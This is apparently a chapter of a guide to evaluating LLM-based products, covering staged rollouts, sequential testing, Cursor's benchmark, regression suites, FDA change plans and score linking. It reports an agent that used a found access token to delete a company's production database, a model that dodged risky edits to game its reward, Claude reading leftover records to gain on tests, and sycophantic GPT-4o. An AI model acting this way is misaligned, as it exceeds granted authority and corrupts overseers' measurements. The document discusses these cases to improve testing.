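### How long a staged rollout takes

Replays and shadow runs can't show what customers do after they get a different answer, so testing that requires some customers to use the new version.

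Suppose a large retailer handles a million requests a day, of which 2.0% fail. It wants an 80% chance of noticing if a new version raises this to 2.5%. The earlier sample-size formula gives

variance = 0.020 × 0.980 + 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.0440

N = 7.85 × 0.0440 ÷ 0.005² = about 14,000 requests per version

With 1% of traffic, the new version gets 10,000 requests a day, so the comparison takes 1.4 days. If the new version is worse, it causes about 70 extra failures in that time, compared with about 7,000 if it had been released to everyone.

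The retailer could finish sooner by comparing the new version with all the remaining traffic, which would give a very precise estimate of the old version's failure rate. The test would then need about 7,700 requests to the new version, which takes less than a day. But customers may ask for different things on weekends, so it's safer to test for a full week before releasing the new version to everyone.

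The retailer should assign each customer to one version, so that nobody switches in the middle of a conversation. But one customer's requests often fail together, like related tasks in a suite, so the retailer needs more of them. If customers send m requests each and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five requests per customer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The retailer then needs about 25,000 requests per version, which takes 2.5 days.

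Small companies have a much harder time collecting enough requests. For a company that handles 2,000 requests a day, 1% of traffic is 20 requests, so reaching 14,000 would take almost two years. Splitting the traffic in half would take two weeks but would expose half the customers to the risk. A small company can use a 1% rollout to catch a version that fails constantly, but not one that fails slightly more often than the current one.

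The two versions also need to run at the same time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often changed more while one model was in service than when a new model replaced it. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this variation. Evaluators who compare this week's new version with last week's old one could easily attribute a difference to the model when it has another cause.

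### Looking at the results early

Teams don't want to wait 1.4 days to stop a harmful release, so they check the results as they come in. This causes a statistical problem if they use an ordinary significance test and stop at the first significant result.

Suppose two versions are equally good and the team tests for a difference five times, at equal intervals, with a 5% threshold. If each test used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

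1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

But each look includes all the data from the previous ones, so the results tend to agree. Allowing for this overlap, the chance is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and it rises with each further look.

Sequential tests let a team check results repeatedly without raising the false-alarm rate. The simplest kind uses the same stricter threshold at every look. With five looks, the team stops only if the p-value is below 0.0158, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. This increases the maximum sample from about 14,000 to 17,000 requests per version. Another kind starts with an extremely strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.041 by the last look. It needs only about 3% more requests than a single test, but it's slow to stop a moderately harmful release, so the first kind usually suits a rollout better.

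A team that wants to look after every request can use imaginary bets, like those that Li used to monitor an LLM judge. The retailer starts with $1 and bets that the new version's failure rate has risen from 2.0% to 2.5%. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.025 ÷ 0.020 = 1.25, and each success multiplies it by 0.975 ÷ 0.980 = 0.995. If the true rate is still 2.0%, the bet is fair, because on average the multiplier is

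0.020 × 1.25 + 0.980 × 0.995 = 1

As with Li's bets, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting value is then at most 1 in 20, so setting the alarm at $20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

If the failure rate has risen to 2.5%, the alarm goes off after a little over 5,000 requests on average, or about half a day at 1% of traffic. If the new version fails 10% of the time, the alarm goes off after fewer than 200 requests, or about 25 minutes. But this form of the test assumes that the old version's failure rate stays at 2.0%. A holiday sale could raise failures for both versions and trigger the alarm, so the team should check the old version's current rate before attributing the rise to the new one.

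### Cursor's benchmark and online experiments

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses A/B tests alongside a suite called CursorBench, now at version 4.1. The suite contains short, vague requests like those programmers type. One is a pasted error report and the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring* reports that the tasks come from the daily work of Cursor's own engineers, who may not work the way its customers do.

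*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures of quality used in the A/B tests. The Keep Rate is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after a fixed time. If the agent writes 200 lines and 150 are still there a week later, the Keep Rate is 75%. For the second measure, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the user is satisfied, which is probable if they move on to another feature and improbable if they paste an error report.

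A change that helps a lot in offline tests can help only a little on live traffic. When Cursor gave its agent a search tool that finds code by meaning, accuracy on its offline tests rose by 12.5%. In an A/B test, ZenML reports, code retention rose by only 0.3%, or 2.6% in large projects. These figures measure different things, and many requests don't require a search, so the offline gain may be real but rarely matter. In another experiment, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarizing long conversations, but the difference in quality was negligible and Cursor set the idea aside.

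According to Heloir Yan's *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (2026), Cursor's March 2026 post on comparing models reported that public benchmarks sometimes scored the models developers preferred no higher than less popular ones. CursorBench's rankings agreed better with Cursor's online measures than public benchmarks did. Even so, Cursor uses online experiments to catch differences between automated scores and developers' satisfaction, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*.

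Outsiders can't check how strong the agreement is. *Evaluation-First* (2026), a commentary on Cursor's methods, points out that the company hasn't published its Keep Rates or the sizes of its experiments. The sizes matter because the effects are so small. To detect a change of 0.3 percentage points in a Keep Rate near 75%, a team would need about 330,000 independent edits per version.

### Ratings that reward what pleases

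Users' reactions show what they like, which may not be what the team should want. A customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids will probably give the agent a high rating. The shop's A/B test could therefore favor an agent that grants such refunds, much as OpenAI's A/B tests favored the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

The Keep Rate is harder to inflate, but people keep bad code that they haven't checked. It can even rise when an agent becomes less useful. Suppose users keep 90 of 100 easy edits and 30 of 100 risky ones, for a Keep Rate of 60%. If the agent stops attempting the risky edits, the Keep Rate rises to 90%, but users lose 30 edits they would have kept.

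Something similar happened when Cursor trained its model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the training worked overall. In an A/B test, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward system didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed this through monitoring and corrected the reward.

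### Monitoring after release

Once everyone has the new version, no old version is running beside it, so the team has to compare current measurements with earlier ones and decide which changes deserve attention.

Cursor tracks failed tool calls. Heule and Katz treat any error of an unknown kind as a bug, so Cursor sends an alert whenever a tool's rate of unknown errors passes a fixed threshold. Other errors are normal in small numbers. For example, a search may time out because the tool is faulty or because the user's project is enormous. Cursor calculates the usual rate of these errors for each combination of tool and model, and sends an alert when the rate rises well above it. Every week, an AI agent also searches the logs for new problems and writes them up for engineers.

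Monitoring can find faults that hardly affect whether the agent succeeds. Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes one in Amazon's coding agent. More than a quarter of its text searches were failing without an error message because the agent wrote the search pattern incorrectly. The agent then read files directly or tried other searches, which took about five extra turns each time. A suite that checked only the finished code could easily have missed this fault. Engineers added one line to the search tool's description, and the share of incorrect patterns fell from 26.1% to 0.3%.

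### Rare and severe failures

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS. According to *Evaluation-First*, the agent hit a login problem in a test environment, found an access token with broad permissions, and used it to delete the database and its backups in about nine seconds. The hosting company later restored the data from its own backups.

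A disaster like this barely changes an average. If one request in 100,000 ends this way, a rollout to 1% of the retailer's traffic has only about a 10% chance of producing a single case on its first day, while a full release would produce about ten a day. Replaying more conversations helps, but OpenAI says its method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

The Keep Rate wouldn't measure the problem well either, since it tracks the code an agent writes, not what it deletes. *Evaluation-First* recommends testing separately whether an agent stops when its authority is unclear or an action is irreversible, and adding a new test scenario soon after each such incident. For the shop, that means putting the agent in a copy of the shop's systems, leaving a powerful password where the agent will find it, and checking that the agent asks a person before using it.

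## How teams combine fixed and exploratory tests

Teams tend to run offline tests before live ones so they can fix most faults before customers encounter them. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes this order as a funnel. Evals (evaluations) show whether a change does what the team intended, and an A/B test then shows whether it helps the business. Only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end with the company shipping a positive result, so it makes little sense to run one on a change that doesn't work yet.

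### One upgrade from start to finish

Suppose the shop's refund agent runs on a pinned version of a hosted model. The provider is about to retire that version, and the team wants to move the agent to the replacement. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The regression suite has 400 tasks, and the team runs each one five times. The team sorts the tasks by the kind of harm a failure would cause, as *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends. Each risk category has a written rule about how the agent must behave, which the paper calls a production contract, and a compatibility gate, which is the minimum score the new version must reach before the team adopts it. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured data must follow the required format every time, and security checks must find no violations.

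The team first runs the old version twice. The second run has 61 fewer passes because the test database still contains refunds from the first run, and the agent correctly refuses to pay them again. If the team had run the new version second, it would probably have blamed the new model for the drop. After engineers give every trial a clean copy of the database, two new runs of the old version agree closely. The table shows how many trials passed.

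| Risk category | Trials | Old version, run 1 | Old version, run 2 | New version | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rules | 500 | 492 | 494 | 496 | 485 |
| Identity and privacy | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Refund records | 250 | 250 | 249 | 221 | 247 |
| Explanations and tone | 1,000 | 948 | 941 | 985 | 930 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,940 | 1,934 | 1,952 | |

The new version has the highest total, but it fails the gate for refund records. After each refund, the agent writes a record for the shop's accounting software. In 29 trials, the new model put a polite sentence before the record, so the accounting software couldn't read it. The baseline runs couldn't have revealed this problem because they used only the old model. Engineers fix it by making the agent's software enforce the format.

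Next, a tester spends a 90-minute session on what has changed. According to the provider's release notes, the new model asks fewer questions before it acts, so the charter is to look for refunds that the agent issues too early. Like many customers, the tester writes a little at a time. After "The bowl arrived broken", the agent issues a refund. The tester then asks for a new bowl instead, and the agent sends one as well. This happens with seven of ten new orders on the new version and none of ten on the old one. The regression suite missed the fault because its simulated customers say everything they want in their first message.

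The team writes 12 tests based on the session and shows eight of them to the engineer who will fix the fault. The tests show that customers who complain about a color and then ask for a different one also get both the refund and the exchange, a case the tester hadn't tried. The engineer adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to ask which remedy the customer wants before it does anything. The agent then passes 40 of 40 trials on the eight tests and 19 of 20 on the four that the engineer hasn't seen.

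Since the prompt has changed, the team reruns the whole regression suite. The total rises to 1,976, the best so far, but the identity category drops to 248 and fails its gate. In two trials the agent asked its new question, took the answer as permission, and paid the refund without checking who the customer was. None of the 12 new tests included an impostor, so they didn't catch this. Engineers change the refund software to reject any refund without a completed identity check.

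The team then gives the new version to 10% of the shop's 4,000 daily conversations. It agrees beforehand to revert if the share of customers with damaged goods who have received neither a refund nor a replacement by the next day is significantly higher than with the old version, and by at least three percentage points. After three days, the share is 11% with the new version (20 of 180 customers) and 4% with the old one (65 of 1,620). Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, even allowing for daily checks. The simulated customers had always answered the agent's question, but some real customers report the damage, close the window and expect the shop to deal with it.

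The team reverts. In the next version, the agent refunds a verified customer who doesn't reply within an hour. The team adds simulated customers who leave mid-conversation, reruns the suite, and tries the rollout again. After a full week, the figures are 16 of 420 (3.8%) with the new version and 151 of 3,780 (4.0%) with the old one, so the team ships the new version and keeps the old one ready until the provider retires it.

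The rollout would almost certainly have missed the skipped identity check. If one conversation in 20,000 involves an impostor, three days at 10% of traffic would probably include none. The fixed suite caught the fault because it included tests with impostors, and the team reran them after a change that seemed unrelated to identity.

Some companies have made the early stages of this process very fast. Descript, which makes video-editing software, tests whether its agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) describe how the company replays real users' projects each time the model changes and gets figures on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours.

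### Keeping the suite useful

Each upgrade adds tasks and makes some of the old ones less useful, so someone has to be responsible for maintaining the set. Anthropic tried several arrangements and had the most success when a dedicated team owned the testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks. It also encourages salespeople and customer support managers to contribute tasks, since they know what users want.

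The team needs a rule for moving mastered tasks from the capability suite to the regression suite. For example, it could move a task once the agent has passed all five trials in three successive releases. An agent with a true pass rate of 80% would have about a 3.5% chance of passing all 15 trials, so the rule would rarely move a task that the agent passes unreliably. The team then has to write harder capability tasks to replace the ones it moved.

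Incidents are a good source of new tests. Training material from Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for each incident write a test for it that stays in the suite permanently. It also suggests tracking how long this takes. In an invented example from the material, an insurer's coding agent has a standing instruction not to log complete responses, because they may contain personal details. Somebody shortens the instructions and removes that line, which looks redundant because a separate script already checks the logs for fields marked as personal. The agent then logs a customer's name and phone number from an unmarked free-text field. The script doesn't detect this, but one of the five checks in an old test fails, and the line goes back before the change takes effect.

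A task is stale when the product or policy it tests has changed. After the shop shortens its return period, for example, it should replace the tasks that depend on the old one. The agent is expected to pass regression tasks every time, so always passing one doesn't make it stale. Somebody other than the person tuning the prompt should approve each removal and record the reason, because the person tuning it may be tempted to call a task stale when the new version fails it.

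Teams should hide some of the tasks from the people who tune prompts, and all of the answers from the agent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading records of code changes left over from earlier trials. To prevent a similar problem, the example from Anthropic's training material deletes the test folder from the agent's copy of the project before each run.

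The team should record the version of everything that can affect a score, including the model, prompt, harness, settings, retrieved documents, tasks and graders. The provider's name for a model may not identify it exactly, so Chishti and colleagues also record the date and time of each run. With these records, the team can later work out which differences between two scores come from the agent.

### How closely teams follow this

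There is little public evidence on how many teams work this way. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detail. It draws on interviews, held between February and May 2025, with 19 people building products on language models. Their employers ranged from companies with fewer than five people to the Fortune 500, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. The researchers identified ten practices.

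| Practice | Interviewees who described it |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Trying the product informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Turning impressions into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing practical measures | 14 |
| Making improvised tests reusable | 11 |
| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Making the case for evaluation inside the company | 10 |
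| Documenting methods | 6 |

Documentation was the least common practice, although teams need it to compare results over time. Most interviewees who were trying to make their tests reusable hadn't got as far as they wanted. Several used public benchmarks to narrow their choice of model, but nobody ran a large standard benchmark to evaluate the finished product.

The main finding is that 17 of the 19 interviewees described having results but not knowing what to do with them, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One interviewee's team measured whether the customer's documents supported the answers. When the interviewee asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, they were told only that it would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead the team to withdraw the product.

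Gates help with part of this problem, because the team decides how to respond to a bad score before it sees one. But a gate doesn't identify the faulty component. The shop's team knew to stop because the score was 221 out of 250, but somebody still had to read the 29 failures to find the polite sentence. One interviewee listed six parts of a system that could combine to cause a bad answer, and each might need its own tests.

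Van der Maden and colleagues suggest deciding in advance, for each component, how it is most likely to fail, how the team will notice and what the team can adjust. They also recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the result. Anthropic used this method to find the line in Claude Code's prompt that was lowering its scores. Teams should also test the final combination of changes, because the changes in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial alone.

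The interviews record only what people say they do, and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks. The researchers argue that vibe checks may be a necessary response to how language models behave and that teams should make them more systematic instead of replacing them. The interviews show that experienced people still rely on these checks, but they might also do so because better tests are expensive. One interviewee, who was building a creative writing assistant, did vibe checks systematically, running similar prompts for many characters, reading the results aloud and giving each a mark in a large spreadsheet.

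The evidence for gates is more limited. Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output such as JSON, and ran each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and authentication mostly stayed stable, while output for the JSON tasks varied more between models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python on one task, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that a program might not expect.

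This supports reporting results by category, but the researchers ran the prompts by hand through Claude's website and acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. They also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, and suggest that Anthropic may have changed something without notice. With so few runs, ordinary variation could also explain the different results. Nobody has published a comparison of teams that use such gates with teams that don't.

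### Layers that miss the same faults

Anthropic compares a combination of methods to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering. Each layer of defense has holes, like a slice of cheese, and a fault gets through only where the holes line up. Suppose the regression suite misses 30% of faults, exploratory testing misses 40% and a staged rollout misses 20%. If they miss faults independently, the share that gets past all three is

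0.30 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 2.4%

But methods often miss the same faults. Suppose 10% of the agent's faults are invisible to all three methods, perhaps because everyone at the shop misreads the refund policy in the same way. For each method to miss the same share as before, the three must miss about 22%, 33% and 11% of the remaining faults. The share that gets through is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22 × 0.33 × 0.11 = 10.7%

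This is more than four times as high, although no single method has become worse. A fourth method that shares the misreading can't bring the figure below 10%.

The GPT-4o episode had this problem, because OpenAI's training and its A/B test both relied partly on users' thumbs-up clicks. In the shop's upgrade, the regression suite and the new tests both used simulated customers who always answered, so both missed the customers who left. The rollout revealed the fault because it didn't depend on the simulation.

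A team gains more from adding a method that works differently than from adding another version of one it already has. If an LLM judge from one company grades the regression suite, people or a different model could grade the conversations from the rollout. Testers from outside the team may interpret the policy differently. The team can also record, for every fault that reaches customers, which tests should have caught it and why they didn't. If the same reason keeps appearing, the methods probably miss the same kinds of faults.

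### Audits, daily use and systematic evaluation

Few people in the field would object to using several methods, but they disagree about which to trust most.

Companies in regulated industries have a strong reason to keep a frozen suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, which draws on experience with a clinical research platform, recommends rerunning one whenever the model, the prompt templates or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. The records then show an auditor how the company tested each update and why it accepted or reversed the change. If the company had changed the tests at the same time, neither it nor the auditor could tell whether the update or the new tests had changed the score.

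Freezing a suite also preserves its gaps. The same paper warns that fixed sets of prompts become stale and recommends adding the successful attacks that testers discover. A company can keep the suite frozen while it compares two versions of its AI system, then add tasks and give the suite a new version number.

Others rely mainly on daily use and expert judgment. Willison notes that the Claude Code team releases features to Anthropic's employees first and ships only the ones that employees keep using. This is a demanding test, since people soon abandon a tool that wastes their time. It works best when the staff resemble the customers, as when programmers make a tool for programmers. Van der Maden and colleagues describe a team whose chatbot seemed fine to its developers, but a young Black woman who tested it found it patronizing. Everyday use by Anthropic's staff also didn't catch the bug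 that erased Claude Code's reasoning.

In 2025, people argued publicly about whether teams needed evals. *The Return of the Eval* recalls that the loudest voices in its author's feed were calling evals dead. Skeptics often cited Claude Code, which had supposedly succeeded without any. *The truth about Claude Code's evals* (2025) summarizes a podcast whose speakers replied that Claude Code's makers probably monitored usage and studied errors carefully, which the speakers counted as evaluation. They were partly guessing, but Anthropic's account supports them to some extent. The Claude Code team started with quick changes based on feedback from staff and users. It later added evals, first for narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as whether the agent made its code needlessly complicated.

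This evidence suggests that a team can make a lot of progress without a test suite while its product is new and each change has an obvious effect. Anthropic says this approach starts to fail once a product is in use and growing. Users report that the agent seems worse, and the team can only guess whether they are right. Teams without evals can also take weeks to test a new model, while those with them can upgrade in days. Raindrop, which constantly changes how it detects problems in AI agents, says in *Thoughts on Evals* that it needs evals to make those changes without breaking its live product. Anthropic and Raindrop both sell to teams that build agents, so they have some interest in the advice.

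Critics and defenders of "evals" disagree partly about what the word means. Some critics take it to mean a dashboard of automatic scores, while defenders include reading transcripts and studying errors. *Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit* argues that numbers rarely capture how a product feels and that companies should build a quality assurance department to judge it. But staff who regularly label outputs there would be evaluating the product systematically. Willison (2025) recommends a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evals and see evaluation as part of development, much like debugging. Shankar also led the study that named criteria drift, so their defense of systematic evaluation doesn't assume that a team can write down all its standards at the start.

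Teams still disagree about how much to formalize their testing and how soon. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said the strategy should be proportional to what is at stake. The shop can reasonably rely on a few people's taste to judge its agent's tone, but not its identity checks.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a legal version of this compromise for medical devices that contain AI. Normally, a manufacturer must file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead get a predetermined change control plan approved along with the device. It can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan's testing rules.

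The plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). In the first, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. In the second, it explains how it will develop, test and release them, including the scores they must reach. In the third, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The FDA kept the same three parts in its August 2025 edition.

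In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and the software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it, update the labeling and tell users.

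In another version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't mention this improvement or say how to test it, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise the ability. An unexpected risk would also need a new review.

Several of the FDA's recommendations would suit the shop too. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change, unless it can trace the failure to a cause outside the plan. Developers shouldn't have access to the test data, and a manufacturer that reuses the data should explain how it will keep developers from learning too much from the results. The FDA also asks whether the device's mistakes are likely to coincide with mistakes in the answer key, and whether the manufacturer has criteria for going back to an earlier version.

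The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the rules allow a loss of up to one percentage point, and each of five updates loses exactly one, every update passes a comparison with the version before it, but the device ends up five points worse than the original. The second update would have failed a comparison with the original, because the device was by then two points worse.

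The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but an approved plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, selling the device across state lines generally becomes illegal. The tests therefore have more authority than those of most software teams, but the manufacturer has less flexibility. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and changing the plan usually requires another review.

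The arrangement also assumes that the manufacturer controls when its device changes. Such a plan would be hard to follow with a hosted model that the provider updates without notice, because the new version could reach patients before the manufacturer had run any of the agreed tests.

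## Comparing scores after a test suite is replaced

New tasks make a suite informative again, but they break the continuity between old and new scores. Cursor refreshes its suite, CursorBench, every two to three months, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring*. Digital Applied's *CursorBench v3.1* (2026) reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on version 3.1. The same model scored 27.7% on version 4.0, for which Cursor added long tasks such as investigating a problem and managing jobs. Cursor's changelog contains no warning against comparing version 4.0 with 3.2, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

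Even a small revision can change the results. For version 4.1, Cursor modified the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Cursor's tables for 4.0 and 4.1 share 37 combinations of model and effort setting. Their average score fell by only 0.9 points, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 3.6. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 3.9 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on version 4.0 and 2.2 points behind it on 4.1. Cursor cautions that small differences may be due to chance, but Sonnet 5.5 lost points at all five effort settings, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change.

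### Running old systems on the new suite

The simplest way to compare scores from two suites is to run the old system on the new suite. In the earlier example, the shop replaced its tasks and its agent's score fell from 86% to 80%. If the previous version of the agent scores 74% on the new tasks, the current version is six points better and the new tasks are harder.

Scores from an old and a new test suite are much easier to compare for AI models than for people. An exam board can't ask last year's students to take this year's exam, but *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that the same models can answer every question in every set.

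The team can run the old system on the new suite only while that system is still available. If it runs on a hosted model, the team needs to do this before the provider retires the model. The team also has to decide which harness to use. According to LLM Reference, Cursor attributes part of Claude Fable 5.2's CursorBench score to better prompts and an improved harness. Comparing that score with an older model's original score would overstate how much of the difference comes from the model.

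Rerunning every agent is expensive, and not every revision requires it. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark for agents that use a computer's command line, now numbers its versions according to what people need to do with old results. When the first number changes, they have to rerun their agents. When the second changes, they only need to regrade stored outputs, and when the third changes, they can keep the old scores. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours for each task, so it required new runs. By this rule, CursorBench 4.1 would have been version 5.0, because Cursor changed the time limit.

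### One scale for ability and difficulty

If nobody can run the old and new systems on the same suite, a team can try to estimate how much harder the new suite is. A common starting point is a formula that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for comparing people's results on different tests:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the chance of passing. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. Rearranging the formula gives

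ability − difficulty = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

If each suite is treated as having a single difficulty, a system's ability minus that difficulty equals its log-odds of passing, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is its pass rate. If a system scores 88% on an old suite and 27% on a new one, its ability is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) = 1.99 units above the old suite's difficulty and 0.99 units below the new suite's. Since its ability is the same in both cases, the new suite is about 3 units harder.

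Now suppose a successor scores 50% on the new suite and never runs on the old one. Its ability equals the new suite's difficulty, which is 3 units above the old suite's, so its expected score on the old suite is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−3)) = 95%

The successor gains 23 points on the new suite, from 27% to 50%. On the old suite, it would gain only 7 points, from 88% to 95%. In Rasch's units, the gain is about 1 on both suites. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that progress had sped up when the suite changed.

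Terminal-Bench published scores for six systems on both version 2.1 and version 3.0, so we can test the formula. If the formula fitted perfectly, all six systems would give the same increase in difficulty.

| System | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Increase in difficulty (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 2.6 |
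| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 2.9 |

The increases are similar but not equal. The average increase for the other five systems is 2.8 units, which would predict a score of 24% for Fable 5 on version 3.0, but it scored 34%. Some of this error may be chance, because version 3.0 has only 74 tasks. The new version also seems to separate systems more sharply. The gap between Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 is 0.57 units on the old version and 1.09 on the new one.

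The formula did better on another pair of tests. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A 1-unit difference between models on MMLU corresponded to about 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro when scores were in log-odds, while a 1-point difference corresponded to about 1.3 points when they were in raw percentages. With only six models, the 0.98 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.16.

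Linking works best before the old suite is saturated. Near 50%, an error of one point in a score changes the estimated ability by 0.04 units. If a system's true score is 98% but it gets 99% by luck, the estimate is 0.7 units too high. A new suite that is far too hard causes the same problem because scores fall near 0%.

### Anchor tasks

A team can also keep some old tasks in the new suite as anchor tasks. The change in the system's score on these tasks shows how much it has improved, and the difference between its scores on the anchor tasks and the new tasks shows how much harder the new tasks are.

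Suppose the shop no longer has the old agent, which scored 86% on the old suite and passed 43 of the 50 tasks kept as anchors. The new agent passes 46 of the 50 anchors and 114 of 150 new tasks, for a total of 80%. Its log-odds of passing are 2.44 on the anchors and 1.15 on the new tasks, so the new tasks are 1.29 units harder. Subtracting 1.29 from the old agent's log-odds on the anchors, 1.82, gives about 0.53 on the new tasks, or a pass rate of 63%. The old agent would have scored about 69% on the whole new suite, so the new agent is about 11 points better.

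That estimate depends heavily on a few anchors. If the new agent had passed 44 anchors instead of 46, the same calculation would give a gain of only 3 points. A team with 50 anchors therefore can't measure a modest improvement this way.

Leaked anchors would cause the same kind of error. Anchors stay in use longer than other tasks, so they have more time to end up in a model's training data. If the new model had memorized two of them, the shop could mistake a 3-point gain for an 11-point one. The new tasks would also look harder than they are. Anthropic reports that Cursor's team had a similar worry about a whole suite, CursorBench, when Claude Fable 5 did very well on its ambiguous requests.

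Anchors can also become easier without leaking. Suppose ten of the shop's 50 anchors require the agent to find an order when the customer has lost the order number. If the shop gives its agent a tool that searches by name and date, all ten may become easy, while tasks about tone stay as hard as before. The agent has improved, but the anchor score overstates its improvement on other tasks. Tasks that use the internet have this problem even if the agent gets no new tools. Kapoor and colleagues warn that results from such tasks a year apart aren't comparable, because the agent can find more information online in the later run.

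*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, handles unreliable anchors. The researchers analyze each quarter's results separately, then put the results on a common scale using the anchors, which are questions that appear in more than one quarter. They make a provisional link, drop the 10% of anchors that fit it worst, and repeat this up to five times. They then calculate each link 200 times from different plausible estimates of the questions' difficulty, so that uncertainty about the link carries over into later results.

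Over four quarters, the resulting estimates of question difficulty correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. But each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test takers, and an AI team may have only a handful of systems. Dropping the worst-fitting anchors works only if most anchors are sound. If 40 of the shop's 50 anchors became easier because of the search tool, the method could drop the 10 that had stayed the same.

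Anchors are also less useful for systems much stronger or weaker than those they were chosen for, because nearly every task is too easy or too hard. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) suggests generating new tasks near the limit of such a system's ability and adding them to the existing scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies a version of Rasch's formula to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model doesn't need scores on all of them. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another has scores on B and C, B links the two models.

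Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates models, and it differed between the two versions of Terminal-Bench. Software estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together by finding values that fit all the scores. Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which fixes the scale for the other models.

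WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%, and 47 on ARC-AGI, from 25% to 72%.

Epoch AI puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.2 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5. By the formula, GPT-4 should score about 2% on ARC-AGI and Fable 5 about 97%, so ARC-AGI alone couldn't measure much progress below or above that range.

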